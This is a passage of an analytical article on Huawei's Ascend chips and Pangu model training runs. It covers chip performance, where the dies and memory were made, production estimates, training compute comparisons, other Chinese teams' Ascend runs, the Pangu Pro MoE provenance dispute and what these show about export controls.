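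The H100 is a much faster chip. CSET lists its peak at 989.5 TFLOP/s, so at 40 percent utilization it does about 396 TFLOP/s of useful work. That is 2.4 times the 163 TFLOP/s of a 910B3 at 52 percent utilization, and twice the 196 TFLOP/s of a 910B2 at the same utilization. Even a 910B2 running at 100 percent of its rated peak, which no real training run approaches, would do slightly less useful work than an H100 at 40 percent.

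## How much Chinese computing capacity do the runs represent?

A country can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them, so the number of Ascend chips China can obtain matters as much as their speed. The usual description of the Pangu models, "trained on domestic chips", gives little information about that supply. It would apply even if a foreign factory had made the chips, if the run had used a tiny share of the country's supply, or if nobody outside Huawei could repeat it.

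### Who made the chips

TSMC made the original Ascend 910, so PanGu-Σ ran on chips from Taiwan. The origin of the 910B is less clear. TSMC turned out to have made a large number of 910B dies, though Tom's Hardware described the chip as allegedly made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Tom's Hardware also noted large differences between the 910B's silicon and the original's, but a new design doesn't show which factory made the chip.

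TSMC officially made the dies for Sophgo, another Chinese firm, but reverse engineering later matched them to the 910B, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025) in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They cite an estimate of more than 2 million dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the total above 2.9 million and say this violated export controls. They calculate that this was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, since each 910C needs two dies. SMIC can make the same chips, but TechPowerUp quotes SemiAnalysis as concluding that TSMC made "the vast majority" of both.

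The strongest physical evidence comes from 910C chips that the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart. The firm found TSMC dies and parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

The Korean parts include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung alone provided China with 11.4 million stacks. About 7 million of these arrived in December 2024, between the announcement of US controls on HBM and the date they took full effect. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

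Huawei doesn't name the chip model used in the Pangu Ultra cluster or the factory that made the chips. If they were 910Bs, the cluster needed 8,192 dies, about 0.3 percent of the number TSMC supplied. The memory was probably Korean, because Chinese companies were still making very little HBM at the start of 2026, as Epoch AI notes. So the run is good evidence that Huawei can design chips and write software for them, but weak evidence that China can manufacture them.

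### How much of the supply the runs used

Pangu Ultra's 8,192 chips are about 2 percent of the 400,000 Ascend units that Huawei reportedly aimed to make in 2025, but estimates of actual output vary by more than a factor of two. Huawei also published the model's results in April 2025, so it must have had most of the chips by the end of 2024.

| Year | Estimate of Ascend output | Units | 8,192 chips as a share |
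|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Reported figure in Blablová and Rahman (910B only) | 200,000 | 4.1% |
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 1.6% |
| 2025 | Huawei's reported target | 400,000 | 2.0% |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 1.0% |
| 2026 | Epoch AI's median | 1,500,000 | 0.5% |

On any of these estimates, the run used a small part of Huawei's output, and for only about three months.

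Forecasts for 2026 differ even more. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese memory makers to produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's median estimate is five times as high and matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship.

Most of the gap comes from what each forecast includes. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese HBM can support only about 240,000 chips, but it adds 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory and 80,000 newer chips with smuggled memory. The other 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower type of memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for inference (running finished models), so about half of the year's output isn't meant for training.

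Unit counts also overstate Huawei's capacity relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. It also converts each company's output into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated performance, which gives 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. The Pangu Ultra cluster was equivalent to about 2,600 H100s if it used 910B3s, or 3,100 if it used 910B2s.

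High-bandwidth memory (HBM) now seems to limit production more than the processors do. Blablová and Rahman write that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips reportedly work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. But Patel and colleagues calculate that a small share of SMIC's advanced capacity could supply more than a million Ascend dies. HBM is harder to replace, and Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its computing output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

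### How the runs compare with others

Pangu Ultra was a large training run but not a leading one, even at the time. By outside estimates, Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took several times 10²⁶ FLOP to train, dozens of times as much as Pangu Ultra.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-Σ | 2023 | 13 billion | 0.33 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |
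| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 2026 | 18 billion | 34 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Pangu Ultra | 2025 | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Most Claude models | 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Under 10²⁶ |

The last row comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that some of these set new performance records. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes post-training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training. A commenter replied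 that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

Pangu Ultra used about a ninth of that limit. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 73 to 93 days, Huawei would need about 77,000 of the same chips, assuming utilization stayed at 52 percent, which is optimistic for such a large cluster. Still, 77,000 chips are only about 15 percent of the number Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei shipped in 2024.

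Gathering that many chips in one place may be harder than making them. Blablová and Rahman calculate that 400,000 Ascend chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, but they doubt this is enough to create leading models. Dozens of developers share the chips, inference takes up many of them, and large Ascend clusters have a history of poor utilization. Most of these problems concern how the chips are allocated. A developer with a tenth of the chips and 30 percent utilization could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, though it would have no chips left for experiments or for serving customers. Huawei's disclosed runs have used only several thousand chips each.

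Huawei's more recent openPangu-2.0-Pro took about a third as much compute as Pangu Ultra. It trained on 2.6 times as many tokens, but it is a sparse model with less than a seventh as many active parameters.

Better data and model designs also reduce the compute that a given level of performance requires, so a smaller compute total doesn't mean that Huawei had fewer chips available in 2026. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the effect of each by combining model designs and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, and improvements in model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the exact factors may not apply to models as large as Pangu.

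### Whether other developers can repeat them

Huawei released the training code for openPangu-2.0 in September 2026. Outsiders can now study the code, but they would still need a large Ascend cluster to check Huawei's reported speeds. Two other Chinese teams, both working with Huawei, described large training efforts on Ascend chips in 2026.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. The team adjusted all the parameters, which is demanding, but DeepSeek had already done the much longer initial training. Huawei was a partner in the project, and the cluster had at least 1,000 chips, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

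The team started with an open-source training setup that reached an MFU of only 11.67 percent. Communication took up 52 percent of the time the chips spent on individual operations. Unlike in Pangu Ultra MoE, traffic between experts caused little of the delay, because the 910Cs were part of a CloudMatrix384, a Huawei system that joins 384 chips with fast links. Most of the delay came from combining partial results and passing data between pipeline stages.

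DeepSeek's sparse attention caused further delays. It saves arithmetic by reading only selected earlier tokens, but the chips spent most of their time on this step fetching scattered data while their arithmetic units were idle. The team changed how it divided the model, improved coordination between CPUs and NPUs, and rewrote the slowest kernels with an AI agent's help. MFU rose to 34.22 percent. The starting figure is probably closer to what an ordinary developer could expect, since few have a team of specialists and Huawei's help.

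The other team, at the state-owned company China Telecom, trained a model from scratch. *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion active, trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The team lists Huawei as a collaborator and used its MindSpore HyperParallel software. They also designed the model to suit the chip, choosing 45 layers with larger experts over 60 layers with smaller ones. This gave the chip's matrix units more work at a time and raised training throughput by about 10 percent.

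In tests, small delays slowed training more on larger clusters. Reserving certain CPU cores for training, so that other software couldn't interrupt it, increased throughput by 1 to 2 percent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192.

In one test, 1,024 NPUs took 31.8 seconds to complete a training step on 16 texts of 262,144 tokens each, or about 132,000 tokens per second. Counting only the arithmetic from active parameters, this is about 13 TFLOP/s per NPU, less than 4 percent of the peak of a single 910C die. True utilization was higher because attention adds a lot of computation at this length. Most training uses far shorter texts, so this test doesn't describe the whole run.

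The cluster's combined peak rate was at least twice that of Pangu Ultra's cluster, but the run probably used less compute. The model has 17 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 105 trillion training tokens to match Pangu Ultra's compute, three times as many as openPangu-2.0-Pro used. China Telecom released the model as Xing4.1-Preview in November 2026, and anyone can download it. It came third of six models in two tests by the Chinese organization SuperCLUE, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). China Telecom is now training models with a trillion parameters on Ascend chips.

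Other developers have had more trouble. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers often describe CANN, the basic software for Ascend chips, as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help adapt their code. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Ascend chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. In June 2026 Feng still described training as a struggle for Chinese chipmakers, though software can improve quickly.

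### The Pangu Pro MoE dispute

Huawei said it had trained Pangu Pro MoE, a sparse model with 72 billion parameters, on Ascend chips. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training the model from scratch. The group measured how widely the attention parameters vary in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation and said that it had followed the licenses of any open-source code it used. The correlation is suggestive but doesn't settle the question, because models with similar designs can have similar statistics.

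HonestAGI's comparison doesn't cast doubt on the two main runs. PanGu-Σ came out before Alibaba had released any Qwen model, and Pangu Ultra has 94 layers, while Qwen2.5-14B has 48. An anonymous person who claimed to work on Pangu soon made broader accusations about Huawei's models but gave no evidence that outsiders could check.

Even if HonestAGI was right, Ascend chips could have done all the later training at whatever speed Huawei measured. But the model's test scores would be weaker evidence, because they would partly reflect computing Alibaba had already done.

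### What the runs suggest about export controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "right behind us" in AI computing. Huang has an interest in selling chips there, but the Ascend runs give his claim some support. Huawei's utilization rose sharply between PanGu-Σ and Pangu Ultra, although Pangu Ultra was easier to run. Other Chinese organizations are now training large models on the same family of chips. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model near the frontier, Huawei has already made enough chips to do it. backslashN worries that this weakens proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

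Huawei obtained millions of TSMC dies despite the export controls, and Samsung shipped most of China's HBM before the memory rules took effect. The runs so far may therefore have depended on foreign parts that China can no longer easily buy. For this reason, Patel and colleagues argue that the controls are working. They estimate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascend chips in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000.

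The prediction that chip production would fall in 2026 looks wrong, since Epoch AI estimates it nearly doubled. But half of those chips have slower memory, and another third depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of the year. Export controls haven't stopped Huawei from doing individual training runs, but they seem to have limited how many chips it can make for them.

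The cost to China is harder to judge. According to Blablová and Rahman, a 910B at about $16,000 offered roughly the same rated performance per dollar as an H100 in 2022, but it used about 50 percent more energy per operation. Chinese-made chips also need state support because of low yields at SMIC. If the newer Ascend 950DT sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it would deliver less than a third of the rated performance per dollar of Nvidia's B300.

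More Chinese memory won't necessarily close the gap with Nvidia in computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times.
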